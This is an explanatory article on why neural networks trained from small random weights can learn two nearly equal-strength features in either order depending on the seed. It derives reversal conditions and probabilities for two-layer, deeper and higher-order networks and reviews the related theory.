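# When near-equal features make a neural network's learning order depend on the random seed

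## What learning order means and what sets it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network's outputs come closer to the target outputs in a set of examples. The usual method, gradient descent, moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to a fixed step size (η). When gradient descent starts from very small weights, the error tends to stay flat for a while, drop sharply, then go flat again. At each drop, the network has learned one more feature, a pattern in the inputs that helps to predict the target. The learning order is the order in which the network learns its features. The feature most strongly related to the target usually comes first.

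Suppose we train a small network on a data set with two features, of strengths 1.00 and 0.95. A random number generator sets the initial weights, and a single integer, the seed, determines everything it generates. The network may learn the 1.00 feature first with one seed but the 0.95 feature first with another, even with the same data and step size. Learning the 0.95 feature first is an order reversal. Someone who trained only once, with the second seed, would rank the two features in the wrong order.

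### The mode equation

The exact form of "strongest first" comes from a simplified model. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of linear networks, which only multiply the input by one weight matrix after another. A two-layer linear network can compute only what a single matrix can, but it trains differently because the gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weights as a factor.

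If the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and with equal variance, training depends on the data only through the input-output correlation matrix, which records how strongly each output correlates with each input. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two patterns are correlated. In a linear network, the modes are the features, and s is the feature strength.

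*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses a toy data set with four items (canary, salmon, oak, rose) and a few properties, such as moving or having petals. One mode covers what all four items share, one separates animals from plants, one separates canary from salmon, and one separates oak from rose. Their strengths are in the ratio 2.65 : 1.73 : 1 : 1. The last two are exactly equal, so orderly data can produce ties.

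Write c for how strongly the first layer carries a given mode and d for how strongly the second layer carries it. The network's learned strength for the mode is the product a = cd, and gradient descent with a small step size changes the two factors according to

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)  and  τ dd/dt = c(s − cd).

Here t counts passes through the data and τ is 1/η. From small starting weights c and d soon become nearly equal, and the pair then collapses into a single equation for the learned strength:

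τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Its solution is an S-shaped curve that begins at the starting value a(0) and levels off at s:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a(0)).

The learning time of a feature is the time at which it reaches half its final strength. On this curve, as Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning*, note, the sharp rise falls at (τ/2s) ln(s/a(0) − 1). For small starts that is very nearly

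t ≈ (τ/2s) ln(s/a(0)).

The 2013 paper gives a learning time twice as long, (τ/s) ln(s/ε), because it counts a mode as learned only once its strength is within ε of s. The strength's curve over time is symmetric about its midpoint, so the second half of the climb takes as long as the first.

Three modes with strengths 3, 2 and 1, all starting at 0.001, show what a clear order looks like.

| Strength s | Learning time (in units of τ) | Share of final strength at t = 1.33τ |
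|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.90 | 9% |
| 1 | 3.45 | 1.4% |

When the strongest mode is half learned, the weakest has barely been learned. The mode of strength 1 would have to start about 22 times higher to overtake the mode of strength 2.

The equation holds only if the step size is small, the two layers carry each mode about equally (balanced weights), and the modes do not interfere with one another (decoupled weights). *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) adds a fourth condition, that the labels contain no noise. Random starting weights are only roughly balanced and decoupled, and while the modes still overlap, they compete for the same hidden units.

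Saxe and colleagues tested how much this matters in 2013. They trained networks on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features, and compared the formula with simulations from small random weights. The curves agreed reasonably well, even for a network with nonlinear (tanh) units, although they caution that this last agreement probably depends on the problem. Over 100 random starts, competition delayed the half-learning times relative to the formula. Such delays can change the order of two close modes if they vary from seed to seed instead of shifting all modes equally. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, describes a balanced and decoupled start from which learning does not happen in stages at all, and leaves open whether coupling between all the modes is enough to guarantee that it does.

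### Why strength enters as 1/s and the start only through a logarithm

While a is much smaller than s, the factor (s − a) is close to s, and the mode equation becomes τ da/dt ≈ 2sa. The learned strength a then grows exponentially at rate 2s/τ, doubling every 0.35τ/s. The learning time is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the time each one takes. The time per doubling depends on the strength s, which gives the learning time its factor of 1/s. The number of doublings depends only weakly on the starting value, because a start twice as high saves exactly one doubling.

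For a mode with strength s = 1 and starting value a(0) = 0.001, doubling a(0) shortens the learning time by about 10%, from 3.45τ to 3.11τ. Doubling s instead shortens it to 1.90τ.

Depth creates the exponential phase. In a one-layer network the learned strength b obeys τ db/dt = s − b, with no factor of b multiplying the right side, so growth does not speed up as b increases. Every mode that starts at zero reaches half its final strength at the same time, 0.69τ, regardless of s. Saxe and colleagues noted in 2018 that two-layer networks learn modes in waves, while one-layer networks learn essentially all of them at once.

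Measured learning times mostly agree with the 1/s rule. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) varied the weight of the weakest mode in the data and found that, for deep models, learning time plotted against 1/strength on logarithmic axes had a slope close to 1. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, found a weaker dependence in two-layer linear networks trained on random regression problems, where cutting a mode's strength by a factor of 50 made learning only about 9 times slower. The logarithm is one likely reason. If the starting weights are not tiny, a very weak mode starts close to its target and needs few doublings to reach it, which partly offsets its slower growth. In the same experiments, networks trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, still learned the dominant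 mode first.

### Where the randomness comes in

**The starting weights** set a(0) separately for each feature. With many hidden units, c and d are lists of numbers, one entry per unit, and a random start makes the two lists unrelated. Early in training their sum grows exponentially while their difference shrinks, so a(0) in the formula should be the squared length of c(0) + d(0), divided by four. This value, the initial overlap, measures how far the random weights already point along that feature before training. Its typical size is the initialization scale (ε).

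Shrinking the starting weights does remove some kinds of randomness. *When Representations Align* (2024) derives that, as the starting weights go to zero, the final distance between the network's internal representations of two inputs no longer depends on chance. But two runs can reach the same final distance after learning the features in opposite orders.

**Data sample.** A network trains on a finite set of examples, so the strengths in the mode equation are the singular values of that set, which differ from those of the process that generated it. Lampinen and Ganguli found that, in large networks trained on noisy targets, a feature whose true strength is below a threshold does not show up in the sample, while one above the threshold appears stronger than it is. A new sample can bring two close strengths closer together or reverse their order.

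**Minibatch order.** In practice, each training step uses a small random batch of examples, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the full gradient, and the noise depends on which examples are in the batch.

A single seed often controls all of this at once, but an experimenter can fix one part and vary another. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) did this with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few learned features. After training on about 200 million activations, two runs with different starting weights shared about 20% of their features, counting only close matches. Two runs with the same starting weights but a different data order shared 30%. That comparison rests on a single pair of runs, and it measures which features appear, not the order in which they are learned. Still, it is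 a reason not to assume that the starting weights are the only source of randomness in a run.

The seed matters less when the features' strengths are further apart. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026), a study of sharpness-aware training (a variant of gradient descent that looks for flat regions of the error), ran a network under two seeds on features whose sizes ranged from 1 to 6. Both runs showed the same overall pattern, though the numbers differed. Two seeds are weak evidence, but the learning-time formula leads us to expect the same for plain gradient descent, where widely spaced features can keep their order despite large random differences between seeds.

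When two features are close in strength, their random starting values can determine which one the network learns first. In the opening example, suppose the first seed starts the 1.00 feature at 0.0012 and the 0.95 feature at 0.0009. Their learning times are then 3.36τ and 3.66τ. If the second seed starts them at 0.0010 and 0.0015, the times are 3.45τ and 3.39τ, so the network learns the weaker feature first. For this pair, starting the weaker feature about a third higher than the stronger one is enough to offset the 5% gap in strength, though the difference needed generally also depends on the initialization scale.

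### What counts as learned first

Learning order depends on when a feature counts as learned, and there are two natural criteria. One is reaching a set share of the feature's own final strength, such as the half that defines the learning time or the 80% cutoff that Rabinowitz also measured. The other is reaching an absolute strength that is the same for all features, such as 0.5. The two criteria give the same order for features of strengths 3, 2 and 1 that start equal, but they can disagree near a tie, because a weaker feature with a head start leads early in training and a stronger one catches up later.

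Suppose a third seed starts the 1.00 feature at 0.0010 and the 0.95 feature at 0.0014.

| Criterion | Time for s = 1.00 | Time for s = 0.95 | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned strength of 0.1 | 2.35τ | 2.30τ | weaker |
| Half of own final strength | 3.45τ | 3.43τ | weaker |
| Learned strength of 0.5 | 3.45τ | 3.49τ | stronger |
| 80% of own final strength | 4.15τ | 4.16τ | stronger |

All four rows describe the same run. At a low threshold, the order depends mostly on the starting values, while a high threshold gives the difference in growth rate more time to affect it. Using the same threshold for both features also favours the stronger one, since 0.5 is half of 1.00 but more than half of 0.95. The weaker feature never reaches a threshold above 0.95.

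Half of a feature's own final strength is the more useful default threshold. Each S-curve is steepest there, so small measurement errors shift the time least, and the threshold applies equally to features of different sizes. In a run as close as this one, though, "first" means little without a stated criterion, and an order that flips between the 50% and 80% thresholds is better reported as a tie.

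The criterion for when a mode counts as learned can matter even when strengths are far apart, if the training rule is not ordinary gradient descent. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, an idealized version of the Muon optimizer. The spectral rule grows all modes at the same speed until each one saturates, so the time to finish a mode rises with the square root of its strength. Modes of strength 3 and 1 tie if both must reach the same absolute threshold, but if each must reach half of its own final strength, the weaker one comes first, in 58% of the time the stronger one takes.

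## Estimating the gap needed in a two-layer network

In the opening example, a 5% gap in strength did not fix the order. Below, we use the learning-time formula for a two-layer linear network to estimate how wide the gap has to be. This derivation is ours and is not a published theorem. The published proofs at the end of the section mostly concern a stricter question.

### The reversal condition

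Feature 2, the weaker one, reaches half of its final strength before feature 1 when

ln(s2/a2(0)) / s2 < ln(s1/a1(0)) / s1.

Substituting s2 = s1(1 − δ) and solving for the ratio of the starting values gives

a2(0)/a1(0) > (1 − δ) · (s1/a1(0))^δ.

The right-hand side is the head start the weaker feature needs. For strengths of 1.00 and 0.95 and a1(0) = 0.001, it is 1.34, the "about a third higher" figure from the opening example.

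The exponent δ comes from how long both features grow exponentially. During this period, the logarithm of the stronger feature's learned strength grows faster than the weaker one's by 2(s1 − s2)/τ, or 2δs1/τ. The period lasts about (τ/2s1) ln(s1/a1(0)), so the stronger feature's log strength gains a total of δ ln(s1/a1(0)) on the weaker one's. The factor (1 − δ) slightly reduces the head start the weaker feature needs to be learned first, because its final strength, and so its halfway mark, is lower.

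Taking logarithms turns the condition into

ln(a2(0)/a1(0)) > δ ln(s1/a1(0)) + ln(1 − δ).

For a small gap, the right-hand side is close to δ(ln(s/ε) − 1), and for a very small starting value it is close to δ ln(s/ε). The left-hand side varies from seed to seed. If both features draw their starting values from the same distribution, it averages zero, and its standard deviation is the run-to-run spread. The learning order is therefore consistent across seeds when δ ln(s/ε) is large compared with that spread, and either order is about equally likely when it is small.

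Shrinking the starting weights makes the learning order less dependent on the random seed, but the effect grows slowly. For s = 1, reducing ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ doubles ln(s/ε), which doubles both the stronger feature's gain and the training time. Because the learned strength is a product of two layers, this reduction requires dividing every weight by about 32.

### How often a random start reverses the order

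To turn the condition into a probability, suppose that s1 = 1 and that ln a(0) is normally distributed with mean ln ε and standard deviation 0.5, independently for each feature. Since a1(0) appears on both sides of the condition, we collect the random terms on the left. Their sum is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5·√(1 + (1 − δ)²), and a reversal happens when it exceeds δ ln(1/ε) + ln(1 − δ).

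| Relative gap δ | Head start needed, ε = 10⁻³ | Seeds with a reversal | Head start needed, ε = 10⁻⁶ | Seeds with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.13× | 43% | 1.29× | 36% |
| 0.05 | 1.34× | 33% | 1.90× | 18% |
| 0.1 | 1.80× | 19% | 3.58× | 3% |
| 0.2 | 3.2× | 4% | 12.7× | under 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 5.6× | 0.2% | 44× | effectively none |

At a gap of 5% and a starting value of 10⁻³, one seed in three gives the wrong ranking. Three runs would then all agree about a third of the time, so seeing the same order in all three is only weak evidence that the order doesn't depend on the seed.

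In the table, a feature counts as learned when it reaches half its final strength. For δ = 0.05 and ε = 10⁻³, this gives a reversal rate of 33%, compared with 39% for a threshold of 10% and 30% for a threshold of 80%. The choice of threshold affects the reversal rate here much less than the gap does.

Even when their order is safe, two features can rise at almost the same time. With equal starts of 10⁻³ and a 5% gap, their halfway points are only 0.15τ apart, while each feature takes about 2.2τ to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength. The error curve shows a single drop, so finding the order near a tie requires tracking each feature separately.

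### How width narrows the spread

We assumed a spread of 0.5, but we can compute it for a network with n hidden units and normally distributed starting weights. The starting value a(0) is proportional to a sum of n independent squares, one per hidden unit. This sum has a relative standard deviation of √(2/n), which for large n is also the standard deviation of ln a(0). The two features have independent starting values, so the spread of ln(a2(0)/a1(0)) is √2 times larger, or 2/√n.

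Call the gap at which δ ln(s/ε) equals this spread the critical gap:

critical gap ≈ 2 / (√n · ln(s/ε)).

With n = 100, s = 1 and ε = 10⁻³, the critical gap is 0.2/6.9, or about 3%. The critical gap is the middle of the uncertain range, where a little under one seed in five still reverses the order. The table therefore also gives the gap at which only 1% of seeds do.

| Hidden units n | Spread 2/√n | Critical gap, ε = 10⁻³ | Gap for 1% reversals, ε = 10⁻³ | Critical gap, ε = 10⁻⁶ | Gap for 1% reversals, ε = 10⁻⁶ |
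|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 9.2% | 23% | 4.6% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 2.9% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The earlier table's standard deviation of 0.5 corresponds to a network with about nine hidden units. In networks this narrow, ln a(0) has a longer tail toward low values than a normal distribution, so the table somewhat underestimates the small chance of a reversal at a wide gap.

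Width helps only if the starting scale stays small. The typical starting value ε is nv/2, where v is the variance of each starting weight. A common initialization sets v to 1/n, which makes ε about 0.5 at any width. A feature of strength 1 then starts half learned, so there is no exponential phase and the estimate does not apply. To keep ε at 10⁻³ with 100 hidden units, the weights need a standard deviation of about 0.0045.

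Saxe and colleagues ran simulations in 2013 with 32 hidden units and a starting strength of 10⁻⁶. For these values, the formula gives a critical gap between 1.9% and 2.6% for any feature strength from 1 to 100. The range is narrow because feature strength enters only through the logarithm.

### Inputs with unequal variance

The analysis so far assumes whitened inputs, but real inputs are not whitened. *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) solves the two-layer case for inputs that vary by different amounts in different directions, as long as those directions line up with the modes of the input-output correlation. If λ is the input variance along a feature's direction, the feature still grows at rate 2s/τ, but its learned strength levels off at s/λ instead of s.

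With this change, the learning time becomes (τ/2s) ln(s/(λa(0))), and the reversal condition keeps its form if λa(0) replaces a(0) for each feature. Higher input variance therefore shortens the learning time, as a larger a(0) would. At ε = 10⁻³ and a 5% gap, the weaker feature is learned first in most runs once its input variance is more than about a third higher than the stronger one's. This shift is the same for every seed, so the learning order can be stable across seeds without following the strengths. The shift depends on measuring each feature against its own final strength, because λ has almost no effect on the early part of the curve.

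Gidel and colleagues checked both assumptions on image data, using measures that run from 0 (the assumption holds exactly) to 1. For whitened inputs, the violation was about 0.7 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. For the weaker assumption, it was 0.028, 0.030 and 0.17 respectively, so the version with λ suits data like these better.

### Whether close features grow separately

The estimate also assumes that each feature grows alone, which a random start does not guarantee. Each feature has a list of n weights to the hidden units, and two random lists overlap, typically with a cosine of about 1/√n. In the full equations of Saxe and colleagues, this overlap adds a competition term to each feature's growth, which pushes its weights away from the other feature's until the two lists are at right angles. The term is cubic in the weights, so it is negligible while they are tiny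 and starts to matter only when the learned strengths approach their final values.

Near-equal features also raise a subtler problem of alignment, which *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* describes. Each layer of a linear network has its own singular vectors, which give each mode an input direction and an output direction. Two neighbouring layers are aligned when each mode's output direction in the first layer is exactly its input direction in the next. The mode equation assumes alignment.

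Modes with well-separated strengths align almost automatically. In the small-step limit, training conserves the imbalance, which is the difference between W1W1ᵀ and W2ᵀW2 for neighbouring layers W1 and W2, so an imbalance that starts small because the initial weights are small stays small. The survey shows that, for every pair of modes, this limits the product of their misalignment and (sᵢ² − sⱼ²)², where sᵢ and sⱼ are their strengths within a layer. When the strengths differ a lot, the misalignment must be close to zero. When they are nearly equal, the product is small whatever the misalignment, so the limit doesn't constrain it. A layer that stretches two directions by the same amount acts the same way if we rotate both directions together, so the imbalance cannot determine a unique pair of directions.

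The survey includes a simulation of this effect in a five-layer network with four modes. When neighbouring singular values were 1.5 apart, the layers came close to alignment. When the singular values came in two pairs, with the values in each pair only 0.1 apart, the layers moved toward alignment as the network learned the first member of a pair and away from it as the network learned the second. But the plane spanned by each pair stayed roughly at right angles to everything else.

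When two features have nearly equal strengths, the network picks out the plane they span early in training, but the first direction it learns within that plane is usually a mix of the two. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) compares early training from small initial weights to power iteration, a method that finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix. Each multiplication stretches the component along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue the most, until that component dominates. If the two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal, both components stretch almost equally, so the direction that emerges first depends mostly on the random initial weights.

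The same quantity, δ ln(s/ε), controls how fast the mixture decays. The cross term between the features, measured relative to the stronger feature's own learned strength, starts at about 1/√n and falls to (ε/s)^(δ/2) of that value by the learning time. At ε = 10⁻³, that fraction is 0.84 for a 5% gap and 0.35 for a 30% gap.

An exact solution makes it possible to test whether the reversal condition still holds despite the blending. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, solved small-step training for a symmetric problem, in which a matrix U must satisfy UUᵀ = Y for a given target Y. Their formula holds for any starting U, including one in which the features overlap. It applies approximately to two-layer networks because balanced ones follow the same kind of equation and, as Min and Vidal point out, any small starting weights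 are close to balanced.

Applying their formula to two features gives a simple answer (this step, too, is a derivation made here). At time t, the stronger feature has reached the larger share of its final strength when

e^(2(s1 − s2)t/τ) > s1a2(0) / (s2a1(0)).

The overlap cancels out of this comparison, apart from corrections of order ε, so coupling between the two features never changes which one is ahead at a given moment. It only delays both, by about ρ²τ/(4s) near a tie, where ρ is the cosine between their weight lists. The delay is about 0.0025τ with 100 hidden units and about 0.03τ with nine, compared with a learning time of 3.45τ at ε = 10⁻³.

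The reversal tables therefore still hold with the coupling, at least for two close features in a two-layer network, but the coupling affects how to read an experiment. Halfway through learning a near-tied pair, the cross term is about ρ/2 of each feature's learned strength, or 5% with 100 hidden units and 17% with nine. Projecting the network's learned matrix onto the data's modes gives a separate, clean curve for each feature. The network's largest singular vector is instead a blend of the two, so it can't be clearly matched to either feature.

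### What the published proofs guarantee

Several papers prove that, under certain conditions, networks like these learn their modes in order of strength. The order can also hold when those conditions fail, and near a tie it often does.

One group of results takes the limit as the starting scale ε goes to zero. Gidel and colleagues give every mode the same starting value and align the starting weights with the data. If time is measured in units of ½ ln(1/ε), each mode's curve becomes a step at time 1/s in this limit, so any gap between two modes is enough to fix their order. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* reports the same transition time, (1/(2s) + o(1)) ln(1/ε), where the o(1) correction vanishes as ε does. This correction matters for near-equal features because it contains the random starting values.

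George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, allow the starting values to differ. They study a regression model with squared weights, whose modes follow the same S-curve. They show that as the starting values shrink to zero, the stronger mode converges before the weaker one leaves its starting value, whatever the ratio of their starts. When the gap is small, this requires extremely small starting values. Their equations imply that, for starting scale ε and relative gap δ, the weaker mode's progress by the time the stronger one converges shrinks only as ε^δ. (The paper prints the exponent with an extra factor of 2, which would contradict its own limit for close strengths.) At δ = 0.05, ε^δ is 0.71 for ε = 10⁻³ and 0.50 for ε = 10⁻⁶. At this gap, if both features start at 10⁻³, the weaker one has reached 86% of its final strength when the stronger one reaches 90%. Starting both at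 10⁻⁶ only lowers the 86% to 81%.

Min and Vidal replace the limit with explicit numbers. They ask for a stretch of training during which the network has learned the first k modes to within a chosen tolerance, while every later mode is still below that tolerance. For a start aligned with the data, their condition rearranges to

δ · (ln(1/ε) + ln C) > 2 ln(s1/tolerance) + ln(largest start / smallest start),

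where C is a constant that depends on s1, the tolerance and the smallest start, and δ is the smallest relative gap between neighbouring modes. The last term is the ratio of starting values from the reversal condition. The tolerance term is new, and it usually dominates. For strengths of 1.00 and 0.95, equal starts and a tolerance of 0.1, the condition holds only if ε is below about 10⁻³⁹.

That figure is so extreme because Min and Vidal's condition guarantees that the rises do not overlap, and a rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2τ. A reversal only requires the weaker feature to cross its halfway mark first, by any margin. For a network with 100 hidden units, the same 5% gap and ε = 10⁻⁶, the estimated reversal rate is about one seed in 2,000. The stricter condition is needed to stop training early and keep exactly one of two features, but not to rank them.

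Min and Vidal's condition is stricter still when the starting weights are not aligned with the data. The right-hand side becomes 2 ln(s1/tolerance) + ln 256 + 4 ln M, where M grows as the starting matrix becomes more lopsided. The proof also requires U to have at least as many columns as the target has rows, and all strengths to be distinct. Min and Vidal discuss fully random starts only in a remark, where they note that the theorem would hold with high probability given a bound on M, but they do not supply that bound.

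Gidel and colleagues also prove a result for gradient descent with a finite step size, under conditions that depend on the gap. For two modes, the conditions become η < 1/(2s1), η < 2δ/s1 and η < δ/(2s1(1 − δ)²). With s1 = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last of these requires a step size below 0.028. They say that an algorithm with larger steps could not distinguish the components, which seems too strong as a claim about learning order. In the early phase, each step multiplies a mode's weights by 1 + ηs, which is larger for the stronger mode at any step size. If two modes start with equal weights, the stronger one therefore stays ahead during this phase even when the condition fails. The condition comes from the proof method, which bounds each curve from above and below and needs the ranges for different modes not to overlap. Their experiment does not test near-equal modes, because its five hidden factors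 had variances of 4, 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4.

Matrix sensing is the related problem of recovering a matrix from a limited number of linear measurements. Jin, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *Understanding Incremental Learning of Gradient Descent* that gradient descent from a small initialization passes through solutions of increasing rank until it recovers the true matrix. *Gradient descent in matrix factorization* (2023) connects this to the problems above by explaining that, with enough measurements, the gradient is approximately the one for factorizing the matrix directly, although carrying results across takes further statistical analysis. Min and Vidal regard the matrix-sensing analysis as the most general available, but note that it does not fully settle how small the random initialization has to be. An experimenter needs that number for a particular pair of close features, and the reversal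 condition gives an estimate of it where the proofs do not.

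## Estimating the gap needed in deeper networks and higher-order tasks

Small starting weights keep the learning order of a two-layer linear network stable only because the signal passes through a product of two small weights, which makes features grow exponentially. Many networks multiply three or more small weights, so their features grow faster than exponentially, and shrinking the starting weights does almost nothing to prevent an order reversal.

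### Growth at order three and above

When the weights are near zero, we can expand the training error in powers of the weights. The first term that contains the data's signal determines how a feature begins to grow. The order of this term, p, is the number of small weights multiplied together in it. A two-layer linear network has order 2 because a mode's learned strength is the product cd. A linear network with D layers has order D.

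Suppose that all the weights carrying a feature have the same size m, the feature's overlap. (In the two-layer network, the learned strength a is m².) The leading term is then −s·m^p, and gradient descent with small steps gives, in suitable units of time,

dm/dt = p·s·m^(p−1).

At order 2 the right-hand side is proportional to m, so every doubling takes the same time. At order 3 it is proportional to m², so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. For any order above 2 the solution is

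m(t) = m(0) · (1 − t/T)^(−1/(p−2)), where T = 1/(p(p−2)·s·m(0)^(p−2)).

The formula goes to infinity at time T, whereas a real feature levels off near its final strength. T is still a good estimate of the learning time, because nearly all of that time passes while the feature is tiny and the final stage is short by comparison. For p = 3, s = 1 and m(0) = 0.001, T is 333 units, of which the first doubling takes 167 and the second 83.

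At order 2, a start twice as high saved about 10% of the learning time in the earlier example. At order 3 it saves half, as much as doubling the strength does. The network first learns the feature with the larger score s·m(0)^(p−2), so the weaker feature comes first when

m2(0)/m1(0) > (s1/s2)^(1/(p−2)).

The required head start no longer depends on the starting scale. For strengths of 1.00 and 0.95 at order 3, the weaker feature needs an overlap only 5% larger to be learned first, whether the weights start near 10⁻³ or near 10⁻⁶. In the two-layer network, the required head start in learned strength was 1.34× when the weights started near 10⁻³ and 1.90× when they started near 10⁻⁶.

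A scaling argument gives the same result without assuming equal weights. If we make every starting weight ten times smaller, the gradient of an order-p term shrinks by a factor of 10^(p−1). The new run follows the same path as the old one, at a tenth of the size and 10^(p−2) times more slowly, so whichever feature led before still leads. At order 2 the slowdown factor is 1, and the extra growth needed from a smaller start favours the stronger feature.

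A higher-order task makes the learning order easier to see within a single run. With equal starts of 0.001 at order 3, features of strength 1.00 and 0.95 start growing rapidly about 18 time units apart, and each needs only a few time units to climb from 0.1 to near its final size. In the two-layer network, the same pair rose almost together. An experimenter who trains a higher-order network once will see two well-separated drops in the error, and may mistake the learning order for a property of the data when the seed determined it.

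### Alternating Gradient Flows

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that covers both kinds of growth in two-layer networks. A neuron here is a hidden unit together with its input and output weights, and the only requirement is that it gives zero output for zero input. At any moment, the framework divides the neurons into active ones, which shape the network's output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero.

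Neurons affect one another only through the residual, the part of the target that the network does not yet predict. Dormant neurons are too small to change the residual, so each evolves on its own. Its utility is the average product of its output and the residual, which measures how well it matches what is still missing. Two things happen to a dormant neuron at once. Its weights turn towards the direction of highest utility, and their overall size, the norm ‖θ‖, grows according to

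d‖θ‖/dt = p·‖θ‖^(p−1)·U,

where U is the utility of a neuron with the same direction and norm 1. Kunin and colleagues then define the accumulated utility, which is p times the integral of U over time. A neuron becomes active when its accumulated utility reaches a threshold that depends only on its starting norm:

- at order 2, the threshold is ln(1/‖θ(0)‖);
- above order 2, it is (‖θ(0)‖^(2−p) − 1)/(p − 2).

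The first neuron to cross its threshold joins the active set, and the error drops as the active neurons settle into a new minimum. This changes the residual, which changes the utility of every dormant neuron. Each dormant neuron then continues from the norm and direction it has already reached.

A neuron's initial size affects the two thresholds very differently. The table gives the ratio of one neuron's threshold to that of another that starts twice as large.

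| Starting norm of the smaller neuron | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.18 | 2.02 | 4.00 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.11 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.05 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

As the starting weights shrink, all the thresholds go to infinity, so Kunin and colleagues measure time in units of the average threshold. At order 2, every neuron's threshold tends to 1 in these units, because the random part of ln(1/‖θ(0)‖) becomes negligible next to the rest. At order 3, the threshold is close to 1/‖θ(0)‖, and shrinking the weights does not make the ratio between two neurons' thresholds any less random, so the seed still has an influence in the limit.

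For two-layer linear networks, the framework agrees with the learning-time formula ln(1/a(0))/(2s). A mode of strength s has a maximum utility of s/2, which gives a learning time of ln(1/‖θ(0)‖)/s. The two expressions match because a(0) is roughly ‖θ(0)‖².

Among Kunin and colleagues' order-3 examples, competition is clearest in a transformer with only linear attention. It receives N input-output pairs and must predict the output for a new input. Each attention head multiplies a value weight, a key vector and a query vector, so the leading term has order 3. A head's utility is highest when its key and query both point along the highest-variance input direction that no active head covers yet. Kunin and colleagues describe the result as a race among dormant heads. The wait for the next head to activate is at least √3/(N·λ²·μ), where λ is the input variance along that direction and μ is the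 largest norm among the dormant heads. The strength here is λ², and doubling μ halves the bound at any starting scale.

The formula is only a lower bound because it assumes that heads align instantly. At order 2 this assumption introduces little error, since the time a neuron takes to turn towards its best direction doesn't depend on its starting scale, while growth takes longer from a smaller starting scale. At order 3, the turning rate and the relative growth rate are both proportional to ‖θ‖, so the neuron is still turning for much of the time it takes to grow. Its starting direction therefore matters as well as its starting norm.

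Kunin and colleagues prove that the framework matches gradient descent in the limit of vanishing step size and starting weights, but they prove this only for a two-layer diagonal linear network, which learns one weight pair per input. That network has order 2 and all its neurons start the same, so it has no random race. For the order-3 cases, the attention network and a quadratic network that learns modular addition, the evidence is numerical, with predicted curves that closely track those of the trained networks.

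A nonlinear network isn't necessarily in the power-law regime. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) analyzes a nonlinear two-layer network whose target has order 2. The network's neurons follow a version of power iteration and learn the hidden directions from strongest to weakest, as linear networks do. To predict how fragile a learning order is, we need to know the order of the leading term. The type of activation function matters only insofar as it affects that term's order.

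### Linear networks with more than two layers

Kunin and colleagues restrict their framework to two-layer networks, but for linear networks of any depth we can extend the mode equation directly. If D layers carry a mode equally, its learned strength obeys

τ da/dt = D·a^(2−2/D)·(s − a),

which for D = 2 is the equation from the first section. From a small start, the learning time for D > 2 is approximately

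t ≈ τ / ((D − 2)·s·a(0)^(1−2/D)).

The score is therefore s·a(0)^(1−2/D), and the weaker mode is learned first when a2(0)/a1(0) exceeds (s1/s2)^(D/(D−2)). For three layers the exponent is 3, so with a 5% gap in strength, the weaker mode must start about 1.17 times as large as the stronger one to be learned first. For four layers the exponent is 2, and the required ratio falls to about 1.11.

To compare depths, we again assume that ln a(0) has a standard deviation of 0.5 for each feature. The last two columns give the limit of very small initial values.

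| Relative gap δ | Two layers, ε = 10⁻³ | Two layers, ε = 10⁻⁶ | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33% | 18% | 41% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 3% | 33% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 4% | under 0.01% | 17% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | effectively none | 7% | 16% |

With three layers and a gap of 20%, shrinking ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ lowers the reversal rate from about 21% to 17.5%, but makes training take almost eleven times as long. Reducing the spread in the starting values lowers the rate more. If we set the required head start equal to one standard deviation, σ, of ln(a2(0)/a1(0)), the critical gap is about σ(1 − 2/D). With the spread of 0.20 that we found for 100 hidden units, the critical gap would be about 7% for three layers and 10% for four, compared with 3% for two layers at ε = 10⁻³.

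These figures are probably optimistic. They use the same spread for every depth, but a deeper network multiplies more random factors, which tends to widen the spread of the product. The equation also assumes balanced layers, but layers are not balanced at a random start.

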